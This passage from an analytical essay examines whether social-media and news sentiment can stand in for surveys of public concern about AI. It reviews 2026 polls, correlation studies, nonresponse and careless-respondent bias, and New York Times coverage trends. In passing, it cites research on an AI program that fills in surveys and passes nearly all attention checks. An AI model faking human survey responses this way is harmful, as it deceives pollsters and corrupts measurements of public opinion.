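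The Dutch match could still be more than a coincidence, because people's general mood could move with the economy and affect everything they write. Van den Brakel, Söhler and colleagues examined this possibility in *Social media as a data source for official statistics* (2016), using a statistical model of the 58 months from June 2010 to March 2015. The model separates each series into a trend and short-term noise. Changes in the slopes of the two trends had a correlation of about 0.92, which is hard to attribute to a shared long-term drift. This is the best result in favor of social media in any of these studies.

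The correlation is high partly because Daas and Puts compared many selections of messages and chose the one that matched the survey best. They had concluded that a single trend was driving both series, but Van den Brakel and colleagues tested this and rejected it. They decided that the two indexes measure different things. In every month, the survey showed more pessimism than optimism, while the social media index showed the reverse.

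### Obama's approval over six years

A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem of shared trends either. *Who's Tweeting About the President* compared 120 million tweets containing "Obama" with the answers of about 287,000 Gallup respondents from January 2009 to September 2014. After smoothing, the correlation between the tweets' tone and presidential approval was 0.67, but it fell to 0.18 when the researchers removed the long-term trend from both series. The correlation within one-year periods also averaged 0.18, and it was negative in 28% of those periods.

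Removing the trend leaves out a real similarity, since Obama's approval and the tone of tweets about him both declined. But presidents usually become less popular in office, and one shared decline is weak evidence that tweets would also detect a recovery. Someone who wanted to know whether approval had risen over the past year would have learned almost nothing from them. The tone of tweets did change sharply after some events that had little to do with Obama's performance in office. It hit a low on the day in 2013 when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions had injured him.

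The researchers also looked for groups of Americans whose approval of Obama matched the tweets better. Combining groups raised the correlation to 0.90, or 0.63 with the trend removed. The two groups with the most weight were Republicans without a high school diploma and people with postgraduate education earning $36,000 to $48,000 a year. These may have been the people whose tweets moved the score. However, the researchers used a model to select from 828 possible groups and did not test it on new data, so the selected groups may have fit by chance.

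### A gap that changes direction

If tweets were always too liberal or too negative by the same amount, an analyst could subtract the difference. Mitchell and Hitlin (2013), in *Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion*, compared tweets with Pew Research Center polls on eight political events in 2012 and early 2013. For four of the events, their figures allow us to calculate net sentiment for both:

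| Event | Tweets, positive / negative | Poll, positive / negative | Net sentiment, tweets | Net sentiment, poll | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court overturns California's ban on same-sex marriage | 46% / 8% | 33% / 44% | +70 | −14 | +85 |
| Obama wins re-election | 77% / 23% | 52% / 45% | +54 | +7 | +47 |
| Supreme Court upholds Obama's health care law | about even | 36% / 40% | about 0 | −5 | about +5 |
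| Obama's 2012 State of the Union address | 21% / 40% | 42% / 27% | −31 | +22 | −53 |

Subtracting 85 points, the correction suggested by the marriage ruling, would have put the reaction to the State of the Union at −116. That is below the scale's minimum, and the true figure was +22.

Mitchell and Hitlin explain this pattern by noting that different users respond to different events. Obama's re-election drew nearly 14 million tweets in two days, while the marriage ruling drew far fewer, probably from people who cared a lot about it. The politics of Twitter users can't explain the pattern. Among adults who posted news on Twitter, 57% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 46% of the public, yet tweets about the State of the Union were much harsher on a Democratic president than the public was.

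### Attention, and help for surveys

Some researchers still defend the original idea. In *Public opinion polling with Twitter* (2016), Cody, Reagan and colleagues found that the tone of tweets correlated well with several traditional surveys. They found a relationship for the word "job", where O'Connor and colleagues had found almost none. Because the two studies disagree about which word works, together they do little to confirm the idea. Most defenders now make one of two more modest claims.

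Posts show what people are paying attention to. Ferg and colleagues followed the same 1,485 politically active Twitter users through the 2016 election, so newcomers could not change the result. The number of tweets was a much clearer signal than their tone. Users tweeted most around the presidential debates and the election itself. The day after the election, the tone of Democrats' tweets dropped compared with Republicans', but the change was small for an event of that importance.

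The number of tweets about a candidate can track poll results without measuring support for that candidate. In O'Connor and colleagues' data, the number of tweets mentioning Obama had a correlation of 0.79 with his standing in the 2008 polls, far stronger than the correlation for the tweets' tone. But the number mentioning his opponent, John McCain, also had a correlation of 0.74 with Obama's standing. Both counts probably rose with election news, which was mostly good for Obama that year.

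The second claim is that posts can supplement a survey without replacing it. *The General Social Media Archive* (Wells, Page and colleagues, 2023) proposes using tweets to show how people discuss a subject and a survey to measure their opinions. It compared tweets on six issues with the General Social Survey, a long-running national study, and found rough agreement on marijuana, abortion and gay marriage, but not on gun control, taxation or climate change. Tweets about gun control were mostly negative, although most respondents favored requiring gun permits. Some of those tweets were probably negative because their writers wanted more gun control, not because they opposed it. The number of tweets was easier to interpret. It surged in August 2019 after mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton.

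Posts could also make a survey's estimates more precise or available sooner. In the Dutch data, adding the social media index to the model slightly reduced the uncertainty of the consumer confidence estimates. Extending the model to include nine earlier years of survey data reduced it slightly more. Van den Brakel and colleagues therefore saw speed as the main benefit, since social media can indicate the mood before the survey results are ready. *Nowcasting National and County-Level Consumer Confidence Indicators Using Social Media* (2025) describes a project that combines posts on X with Google searches and economic statistics to estimate the current month's confidence. Because the survey continues, statisticians can compare each estimate with the survey result soon afterward and notice if the two diverge. To do the same for concern about AI, someone would have to keep surveying the public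 about it at short intervals.

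## What surveys found about concern over AI in 2026, and where surveys err

Several American pollsters now ask about AI at least once a year, so analysts can compare sentiment scores with survey results. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. He included only probability samples, in which pollsters choose at random whom to invite. Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers. The Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos questioned members of standing panels, who had been recruited at random, mostly through letters to home addresses.

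| Pollster | Sample and dates in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 adults, June 22–28 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 3,270 adults, May 4–11 | General view of AI, with a middle answer | 9% positive |
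| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, March 19–23 | Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life, or more good than harm? | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg | 1,320 adults, June 16–July 19 | Will AI's impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years be positive or negative? | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 2,545 adults, October 9–13 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

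In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The net sentiment formula gives −70 for Pew's answers, −37 for Annenberg's and −24 for Quinnipiac's. Pew and Annenberg surveyed the same population in the same summer. An analyst who measured net sentiment of −30 in posts could therefore report a close match with a good survey or a miss of 40 points, depending on which survey they used.

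Much of this difference comes from whether the survey offered a middle answer. When Pew and Annenberg offered one, more than a third of respondents chose it. Quinnipiac made people choose between harm and good, and 34% chose good, nearly four times the share who gave the positive answer in Pew's survey.

Mixed feelings about AI are common. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March survey, also asked about concern and excitement separately. They found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people to tick any words on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI, and only 47% ticked "concerned". YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel, which people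 sign themselves up for, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

Survey estimates of the share of Americans concerned about AI in the first half of 2026 were 47%, 52% and 80%. Quinnipiac's separate question about concern, which produced the 80% figure, comes closest to measuring both how many people are concerned and how strongly. It doesn't subtract excitement from worry, and it separates the 38% who were very concerned from the 42% who were somewhat concerned.

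### Concern about human survival

None of those questions mentions extinction. Quinnipiac University asked about it in a second poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and published on September 30. In that poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a total of 73%. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

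People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire, and "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many Americans expect a catastrophe. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The warnings about AI that filled the news in September may explain some of the gap between 27% and 73%, but people would probably have answered the two questions very differently in any month.

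Other September polls found majorities worried about where AI is heading. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults on a probability panel thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose, however, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it.

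The warnings did not visibly change every answer. When Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm and good in daily life, 53% expected more harm, compared with 55% in March, a difference well within sampling error.

### Trends that disagree

Pew has the longest annual series on general concern. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has since been 51%, 50% and 52%. A change in the question's wording may explain a small part of the rise since 2021. According to Roser, Pew's original question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a definition.

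Someone who followed only this series would conclude that concern stopped growing in 2023. Other questions to national samples point elsewhere:

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% in 2023 | 52% in 2026 |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% in 2024 | 71% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
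| Annenberg: negative impact on the country | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
| Annenberg: oppose new data centers nearby | 49% in February–March 2026 | 61% in June–July 2026 |

Pew asks people to compare their concern about AI with their excitement, which helps explain why its result has hardly moved. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Opposite shifts in different age groups also cancel out in the national figure. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. This makes it harder to test a sentiment score against the national figure, because a platform used mostly by young people could show a steep rise in worry that is real among them but didn't occur in the country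 as a whole.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of the same panel in one year. In about four months, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while views of AI in general did not change significantly. Many angry posts about data centers in those months would have reflected a real shift in opinion, but an analyst who treated them as a measure of sentiment about AI in general would have wrongly concluded that the national view of AI was worsening.

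YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. By late 2024 the total had fallen 10 points to 36%, as MarketingProfs reported, while the figure for Pew's question went from 52% to 51% over the same period. YouGov then found concern rising again during 2025.

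By September 2026, the answers had also split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In a separate YouGov poll on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Worry was also growing in Britain after a week of warnings about AI, as the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates.

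The split changes how a politically lopsided sample biases an estimate. Compared with a sample that has equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, one that is 70% conservative and 30% liberal would have overstated concern about extinction by less than a point in 2023, but would understate it by about 3 points in 2026. An analyst who measured a platform's bias in 2023 and kept subtracting it would now be correcting in the wrong direction, even if the politics of the platform's users had not changed.

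*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the surveys and identifies a lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the field's main gaps. Pollsters have asked many questions but tracked few of them for long, so it is easy to find a survey trend that agrees with a given chart of posts.

### Prompted and unprompted questions

A prompted question names AI, so it shows what people think once somebody has raised the subject. An unprompted question leaves the subject open, and the researcher counts how many people mention AI themselves. This is closer to a measure of salience, and closer to what people do when they post.

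Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the longest series of surveys on whether people name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. In each survey, about 300 Americans list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The Observatory counts everyone who names AI or something similar, such as robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

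While Pew's figure stayed at about 52%, the share who named AI as a cause of extinction nearly tripled. Both results can be right, since many people who disliked AI in 2023 because of jobs or fake pictures may have since heard the argument about extinction. Respondents also had to fill three lines, so some may have named AI without worrying about it.

The series is weaker than its title suggests because its respondents come from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies, rather than from a random sample of the public. The series' author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself but is fairly confident that awareness rose in 2026. That seems reasonable. Even with random samples of 300, a measured rise from 24% to 34% could reflect a true rise of anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, but that whole range is above zero.

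There is less evidence that awareness is growing faster. Measured awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month from April 2024 to December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month over the next eight months. But if the true rise over those eight months was only 3 points, growth slowed slightly.

Limiting respondents to three answers also means that AI's share can rise because people have stopped thinking about another danger. In December 2022, the pandemic was a fresh memory and may have filled an answer that now goes to AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, suspected a similar effect when it put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to name AI, but they were also much less likely to name climate change, which may have left them with an answer to spare.

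That British survey allows a rough comparison of the two formats. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted, whereas about 17% had picked it from a list in a YouGov poll the year before. For climate change, the figures were 58% unprompted and 38% from the list. People who wrote their own answers mostly filled all three lines, while those given a list ticked about two items on average. This difference should have raised every unprompted figure, but AI's was still lower. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may not think of AI until they see it on the list, or may think of it but be afraid of looking silly.

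A survey question can prompt people to express concern even if it doesn't name AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. Most of them might never have mentioned such a concern in answer to an open-ended question.

Salience is even lower when voters weigh AI against other political issues. In the voter poll that Jain reported, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

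This affects which survey a score should match. A count of posts about AI and extinction is a kind of unprompted measure, so it is fairer to compare it with the Observatory's question than with Quinnipiac's 73%. The 73% could still be right even if very few people post about the subject.

### Who answers a survey

Most people invited to take a survey decline or ignore the invitation. Only 1.4% of the voters whom the New York Times/Siena College pollsters called in 2024 responded. Response rates can look much higher in panels, whose members have already agreed to take part. Of the 1,330 people who answered Annenberg's questions in the spring of 2026, 93% answered again in the summer, but that figure leaves out everyone who threw away the original letter inviting them to join.

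A survey can mislead when people's opinions are related to whether they respond, as in the Facebook vaccine survey. This is plausible for AI surveys. Groves, Presser and Dipko showed in a 2004 experiment that people cooperate more readily with surveys on topics that interest them, and people who follow AI closely tend to have stronger feelings about it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50% of adults who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

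Quinnipiac's figures can be used to estimate how much this could distort the results. Suppose people who know a lot about AI were twice as likely to answer as people with middling knowledge, and people who know hardly anything were half as likely. Correcting for that would lower the share who are very concerned from 38% to 36%, and the share who are at least somewhat concerned from 80% to 78%. The effect is small because the sample still includes a reasonable number of people who know hardly anything about AI, and their views are not so different from everyone else's.

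The calculation covers only selection by knowledge. The error could be much larger if worried people are more willing to answer than equally knowledgeable people who aren't worried. Such a difference is less likely when people agree to take part without knowing that AI will come up. Quinnipiac's March questionnaire introduces AI at question 16, so respondents had probably been talking about other things for some time before they learned that it was a topic. Similarly, people join a general panel to answer questions on many subjects, so few can have joined because of AI.

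In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 (72%) answered the questions before the talk, a far higher response rate than telephone polls get.

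The audience was nevertheless much more concerned than the public. The 89 people who answered both before and after Soares's talk gave a median estimate beforehand of about 50% for the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some of these gaps may reflect the years between the surveys, or that Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares also consider self-selection a likely cause, since people chose to attend an event with a provocative title.

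Weighting the audience to match the country on knowledge and occupation would still have produced a figure near 50%. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who had read little, and people from universities did not differ significantly from the rest. These people were unusual in being interested enough to attend a talk on a weekday evening, and weighting could not correct for that because the census does not measure it.

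### Careless and AI-written answers

Roser excluded opt-in polls from his comparison. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

Some people who take surveys for money click through without reading, and this inflates rare views the most. If 10% of respondents pick yes or no at random, a view that 3% of people hold appears to have 8% support. A view that 50% hold still comes out at 50%, and one that 73% hold comes out at 71%. Random answers therefore have little effect on whether a survey finds that most people are worried about AI, but they can greatly exaggerate the size of small groups, such as people who are certain that AI will kill everyone. More than a third of respondents would have to answer at random to turn 3% into 20%, so some respondents in the Holocaust poll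 were probably saying yes to everything.

Pollsters try to catch bored respondents with attention checks, such as a question that tells the respondent which answer to choose. *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from online panels by the think tank AIPI, weighted people partly by whether they had passed these checks. The checks may work against bored people, but they no longer work against software. In a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI program that filled in surveys and passed 99.8% of the attention checks it met.

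Careless respondents do little to inflate the result of the Observatory's open question, because random clicking can't produce the word "AI" on a blank line. However, a chatbot asked for three possible causes of human extinction may well mention AI. If the true share among human respondents was still 24% in August 2026, and chatbots had written about 40 of the 300 sets of answers and named AI in all of them, the result would have been 34%. There is no evidence that this happened, and the Observatory's explanation, that people had been hearing more about AI, is at least as likely. But while the spread of chatbots might make people think about AI, it also makes their answers easier to fake, and these effects can't be distinguished from the percentages alone.

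### What a random draw still provides

Even a randomly drawn survey can be far from the true figure, as the Indian telephone survey of vaccination was. Surveys about AI could also be off by several points more than their stated margins of error, so a 2-point difference between two of them is not worth explaining.

Pew selects its sample at random, so people can join only if invited. Someone who thinks about AI all day can write fifty posts about it, attend lectures and join three opt-in panels, but can't volunteer for Pew's sample. The invitation rule also stops anyone from enrolling a thousand chatbots. A genuine panel member could still paste the questions into a chatbot, though a live telephone interview makes that harder.

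Drawing a sample also gives the pollster a list of the people who did not answer. The pollster can call them again at another hour, offer money to a random few of them, or check whether they live in different kinds of neighborhoods from those who answered. If people who needed six calls are no less worried about AI than people who answered the first, it is more plausible that those who never answered are similar too. An analyst of posts has no such list, because nobody selected a sample of people and asked them to post.

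A panel lets pollsters see whether a trend comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to data centers rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples and by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both times, so newcomers and dropouts did not produce the increase. Individual answers changed more than the totals. The national figure for AI's expected impact on the country hardly moved, although the correlation between a person's spring and summer answers was 0.64. Researchers can follow a fixed group of social media accounts in a similar way, as Ferg and colleagues did during the 2016 election. But a panel member who has lost interest in AI can say so when asked, while researchers get no answer from an account that stops posting about it.

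## News coverage as a measure: thirty years of AI in the New York Times

Pew's annual question about AI goes back only to 2021, but for earlier years researchers can score old newspaper articles much as they score posts. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, did this for thirty years of the New York Times. They call the newspaper a "proxy for public opinion and engagement" and argue that no other collection of texts shows how a general audience thought about AI over so long a period.

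The researchers collected every article that the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was loss of control over powerful AI systems. These ratings come closer to measuring stance than a count of positive and negative words would.

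The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, or a net sentiment of +33 to +50. But the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI eventually rose to more than three times its 1980s level, and worry about jobs also rose sharply.

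Later writers have sometimes misreported Fast and Horvitz's findings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, says the study showed a shift from largely optimistic to more critical coverage. Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles continued to outnumber pessimistic ones, although particular worries became more common.

The trend in loss of control is also less reliable than it looks. The workers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could change an early percentage a lot. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if even one worker ticked it, a rule they chose after checking the labels for another concern, military uses of AI. Requiring two ticks removed all the false alarms there but missed 41% of the real cases. With one tick, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. False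 alarms at a constant rate can't explain the rise, because they would make it look proportionally smaller.

The counting method could have inflated the rise, though. An article counted if any of its AI paragraphs mentioned loss of control. If 3% of AI paragraphs mention it, an article with one AI paragraph has a 3% chance of counting, and an article with four has about an 11% chance. The share of articles could therefore have tripled just because articles discussed AI at greater length. Counting the AI paragraphs per article would show whether this happened.

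### From coverage to "public perception"

The study's title refers to public perception, and one of its research questions is what "the public" used to be concerned about. But the labels describe newspaper paragraphs, so the answer depends on whether the newspaper's content changes with the public's views. Fast and Horvitz acknowledge that this is hard to test directly and offer two pieces of evidence.

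For one check, the researchers trained software on the labeled newspaper paragraphs to recognize fear of losing control, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear became more common there too. But Reddit users read and discuss the news, so the two sources are not independent, and any two rising series will correlate. Reddit users are also self-selected, so the comparison checks one unrepresentative source against another.

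The other evidence is a pair of polls from 2015 and 2016. Fast and Horvitz write that these support their findings, including an increase in existential fear. But a single poll can't show an increase, and they note that nobody had repeated such polls over time. According to its title, the 2015 poll found that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. In the New York Times, fewer than 3% of the AI paragraphs mentioned loss of control. The poll used a prompted question, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much the share of coverage that mentions a fear can differ from the share of people who report it.

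### How news gets selected

People who post on social media choose their own subjects, while newspaper editors choose which events to cover, and the people and companies involved often choose what to announce and when.

Fast and Horvitz's data show how events affect coverage. "Space weapons" was one of the keywords most closely tied to AI articles in the late 1980s, as was "chess" in the late 1990s, after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The prominence of "chess" is not good evidence that Americans in 1997 thought of AI mainly as a chess player.

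Editors also prefer stories about change. *The media and public opinion react to changes in economic conditions* (Soroka, Stecula and Wlezien, 2015) compared more than 30,000 stories from the New York Times and the Washington Post with economic indicators. The stories followed changes in the economy rather than its overall state. If AI coverage works the same way, there will be little news about public worry that hasn't changed since last year, even though one scientist's resignation may get a lot of coverage.

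Sources matter too, and Horvitz himself is an example. He and Fast mention a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, in connection with the rise after 2009. The meeting was part of the work of a panel on the long-term future of AI that Horvitz co-chaired. To illustrate the growing fear of losing control, the paper quotes a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research, which appears to describe the same meeting. The scientists' concern was genuine, but it entered the data as a sign of what the public thought.

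Editors' choices can make coverage negative even when most of the news is good. Suppose a month brings 900 pieces of good news about AI and 100 pieces of bad news, and editors print 2% of the good and 30% of the bad. Readers see 18 good stories and 30 bad ones. Net sentiment, the percentage of good items minus the percentage of bad, is +80 for the events and −25 for the coverage, and neither figure measures what readers think. If editors prefer impressive demonstrations instead, the coverage will be more positive than the events.

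Finally, most Americans don't read the New York Times. A change in its coverage may reflect a new technology editor or an effort to attract a different audience.

### Telling, reflecting and shaping

News coverage could show what people are told, reflect what they already think, or shape what they think next. Researchers need different evidence for each claim.

Claims about what people are told are the easiest to support. They require accurate labels and a sample of outlets weighted by audience size. Fast and Horvitz's data support such a claim about the New York Times, although a published article may go unread.

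To show that news reflects opinion, a researcher needs a survey that repeats the same question for many years, and has to check that opinion moves before coverage does. Wlezien and Soroka (2024), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, did this for American government spending on defense, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. In 17 newspapers, they counted sentences about spending going up and subtracted those about spending going down. For opinion, they used the General Social Survey, which asks whether the government spends too little or too much on each area. Their main model of coverage was:

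coverage this year = a + b × coverage last year + c × opinion last year + d × policy last year + error

The number c shows whether opinion helps predict coverage beyond what last year's coverage and policy predict. It was positive and statistically significant. Newspapers wrote more about spending increases after a year when more people wanted higher spending.

The same method can test whether news shapes opinion, with opinion as the outcome variable. Earlier coverage had no clear effect in the yearly data. When Wlezien and Soroka used only coverage from the second half of the previous fiscal year, they found a positive effect, significant only at the looser 10% level. They conclude that newspapers mostly reflected opinion in these three areas.

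This supports the idea behind Fast and Horvitz's proxy, but it may not carry over to AI. Americans had been arguing about defense and welfare budgets for decades, and the newspapers were covering decisions Congress makes every year. In 1990 most people had probably given AI little thought, so newspapers had less public opinion to reflect. The test also used 114 yearly observations, 38 for each area, while Pew's series on concern about AI has six.

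Experiments provide firmer evidence that news shapes what people do, because random timing rules out the possibility that journalists were following the public. When groups of American outlets published stories in randomly chosen weeks, social media users posted more about the stories' subjects. News can therefore increase the number of posts about AI risk, but we can't tell from a count of posts whether it also makes people more worried.

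### A news index that matched a survey

Economists have shown that the tone of news can track a survey reasonably well. In *Measuring News Sentiment*, Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2020) scored 238,685 articles about the American economy from 16 newspapers, dated January 1980 to April 2015. They used lists of positive and negative words, including one they built for economic news, and a rule for negated phrases such as "not good". The scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with research assistants' ratings of 800 articles. This correlation is modest for a single article, but random errors largely cancel out in a monthly average.

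Some newspapers are gloomier than others, and editorials differ in tone from ordinary articles. Shapiro and colleagues adjusted for both, so that the index wouldn't fall just because the archive held more articles from a gloomy newspaper that month. Fast and Horvitz used only one newspaper, so they didn't have to adjust for differences between newspapers, but they couldn't tell a change in the country from a change at the New York Times.

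The monthly index had a correlation of 0.58 with the University of Michigan's consumer survey over the whole period, and 0.74 after 2005. Its correlation with a second survey, by the business research group the Conference Board, was 0.51. Correlations like these can mislead, as they did for tweets about "jobs", but the evidence for the news index is stronger because it covers several recessions rather than a single dip. News from the two weeks before a new Michigan figure also helped predict that figure, even when the model already included the survey's previous results. Tweets had added almost nothing to O'Connor and colleagues' forecasts beyond what the latest poll provided.

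The pandemic then showed how the index can differ from public opinion. *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19* (Buckman, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that the index began to fall in early January 2020, two months before the consumer surveys. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it was one for forecasting the economy. But the index was wrong about how consumers felt in February, when the Michigan survey found them still confident. The index also fell by a little more than three standard deviations over two months, compared with about one for the survey.

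Econbrowser's *Sentiment by Survey and by Text Analysis* (2023) compared the news index with the Michigan and Conference Board surveys and found that by late 2023 both surveys had diverged from it, this time for longer. The post suggests that public sentiment may have been more negative than news sentiment. A proxy that has matched a survey for decades can therefore stop matching it.

The tone of news can also diverge from the facts it covers. Brookings' *Is the economic news becoming more negative* estimates that inflation would have had to be consistently two percentage points higher, or economic growth three points lower, to explain the negative tone of recent economic news.

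The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco still updates the index, which now draws on 24 newspapers, according to its *Daily News Sentiment Index* page.

An AI version of the index would be easy to build but hard to validate. Journalists and households both notice prices and layoffs, and these affect the mood of both groups, but there is no monthly figure for the risk of losing control of AI. If the survey used to check the index is annual, repeating Shapiro and colleagues' test would take decades.

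### Later collections of AI news

Recent studies cover more outlets and countries than Fast and Horvitz did. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each story and label its tone. The morals of North American articles were more likely to be about caution, with keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", and less likely to be about innovation or cooperation.

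To check whether this meant North Americans were unusually afraid of AI, Piper and Pearman scored another 4,000 articles from the same outlets. These articles mentioned AI or matched the search by accident, but were mainly about something else.

| Estimated share of articles with a negative tone | About AI | Mainly about something else |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

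North American outlets were more negative than outlets in other regions, by 18 to 20 points on AI and 16 to 26 points on other subjects. Their AI articles were less negative than their other articles. Without the articles on other subjects for comparison, the general negativity of North American journalism would have looked like a fear of AI.

The lead in cautionary morals also shrank, from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0, when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. This adjustment may also remove some real concern about AI, since an article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning. The comparison in the table doesn't have this problem.

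Tone also depended on which industry a story was about. The North American articles involving politics, law or entertainment were more negative, while those about health care, retail or computer chips were more positive. A newspaper that moved a reporter from politics to health could therefore raise the sentiment score of its AI coverage without changing its view of AI.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarizes a study in which 86% of 2,240 German newspaper articles from 2016 to 2021 presented AI positively. Other studies found mostly optimistic coverage in the New York Times and more negative coverage in North American articles after 2022. The three studies used different countries, outlets and definitions of "positive", so together they don't show that views of AI have become more negative worldwide.

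Studies differ on whether news or social media expresses more concern about AI. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,773 items about the use of language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. News was more negative than research press releases, Reddit, YouTube and TikTok, although its average tone was about neutral. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive. Posts on TikTok and Reddit were also less likely to mention risks.

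In a master's thesis, *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine and Russia*, Chemodanova (2024) found the reverse. News in those countries mostly covered innovations and often ignored the dangers of AI, which social media users discussed more. The results may differ partly because Chemodanova looked at discussion of AI in general, whereas people who post about using ChatGPT for their health are often recommending it. Differences between countries' media could also contribute.

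News and Twitter can differ in subject as well as tone. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. The articles focused relatively more on the components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, and the tweets on social issues, such as European law. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that neither group of writers is representative of the population. They aimed to map the ideas people use to discuss AI, for which a large, varied collection matters more than a representative one.

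### May 2023 and September 2026

Big news events offer a more direct test. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short, widely covered statement about the risk of extinction from AI. If coverage measures or drives public concern, surveys should have shown a rise in concern afterward.

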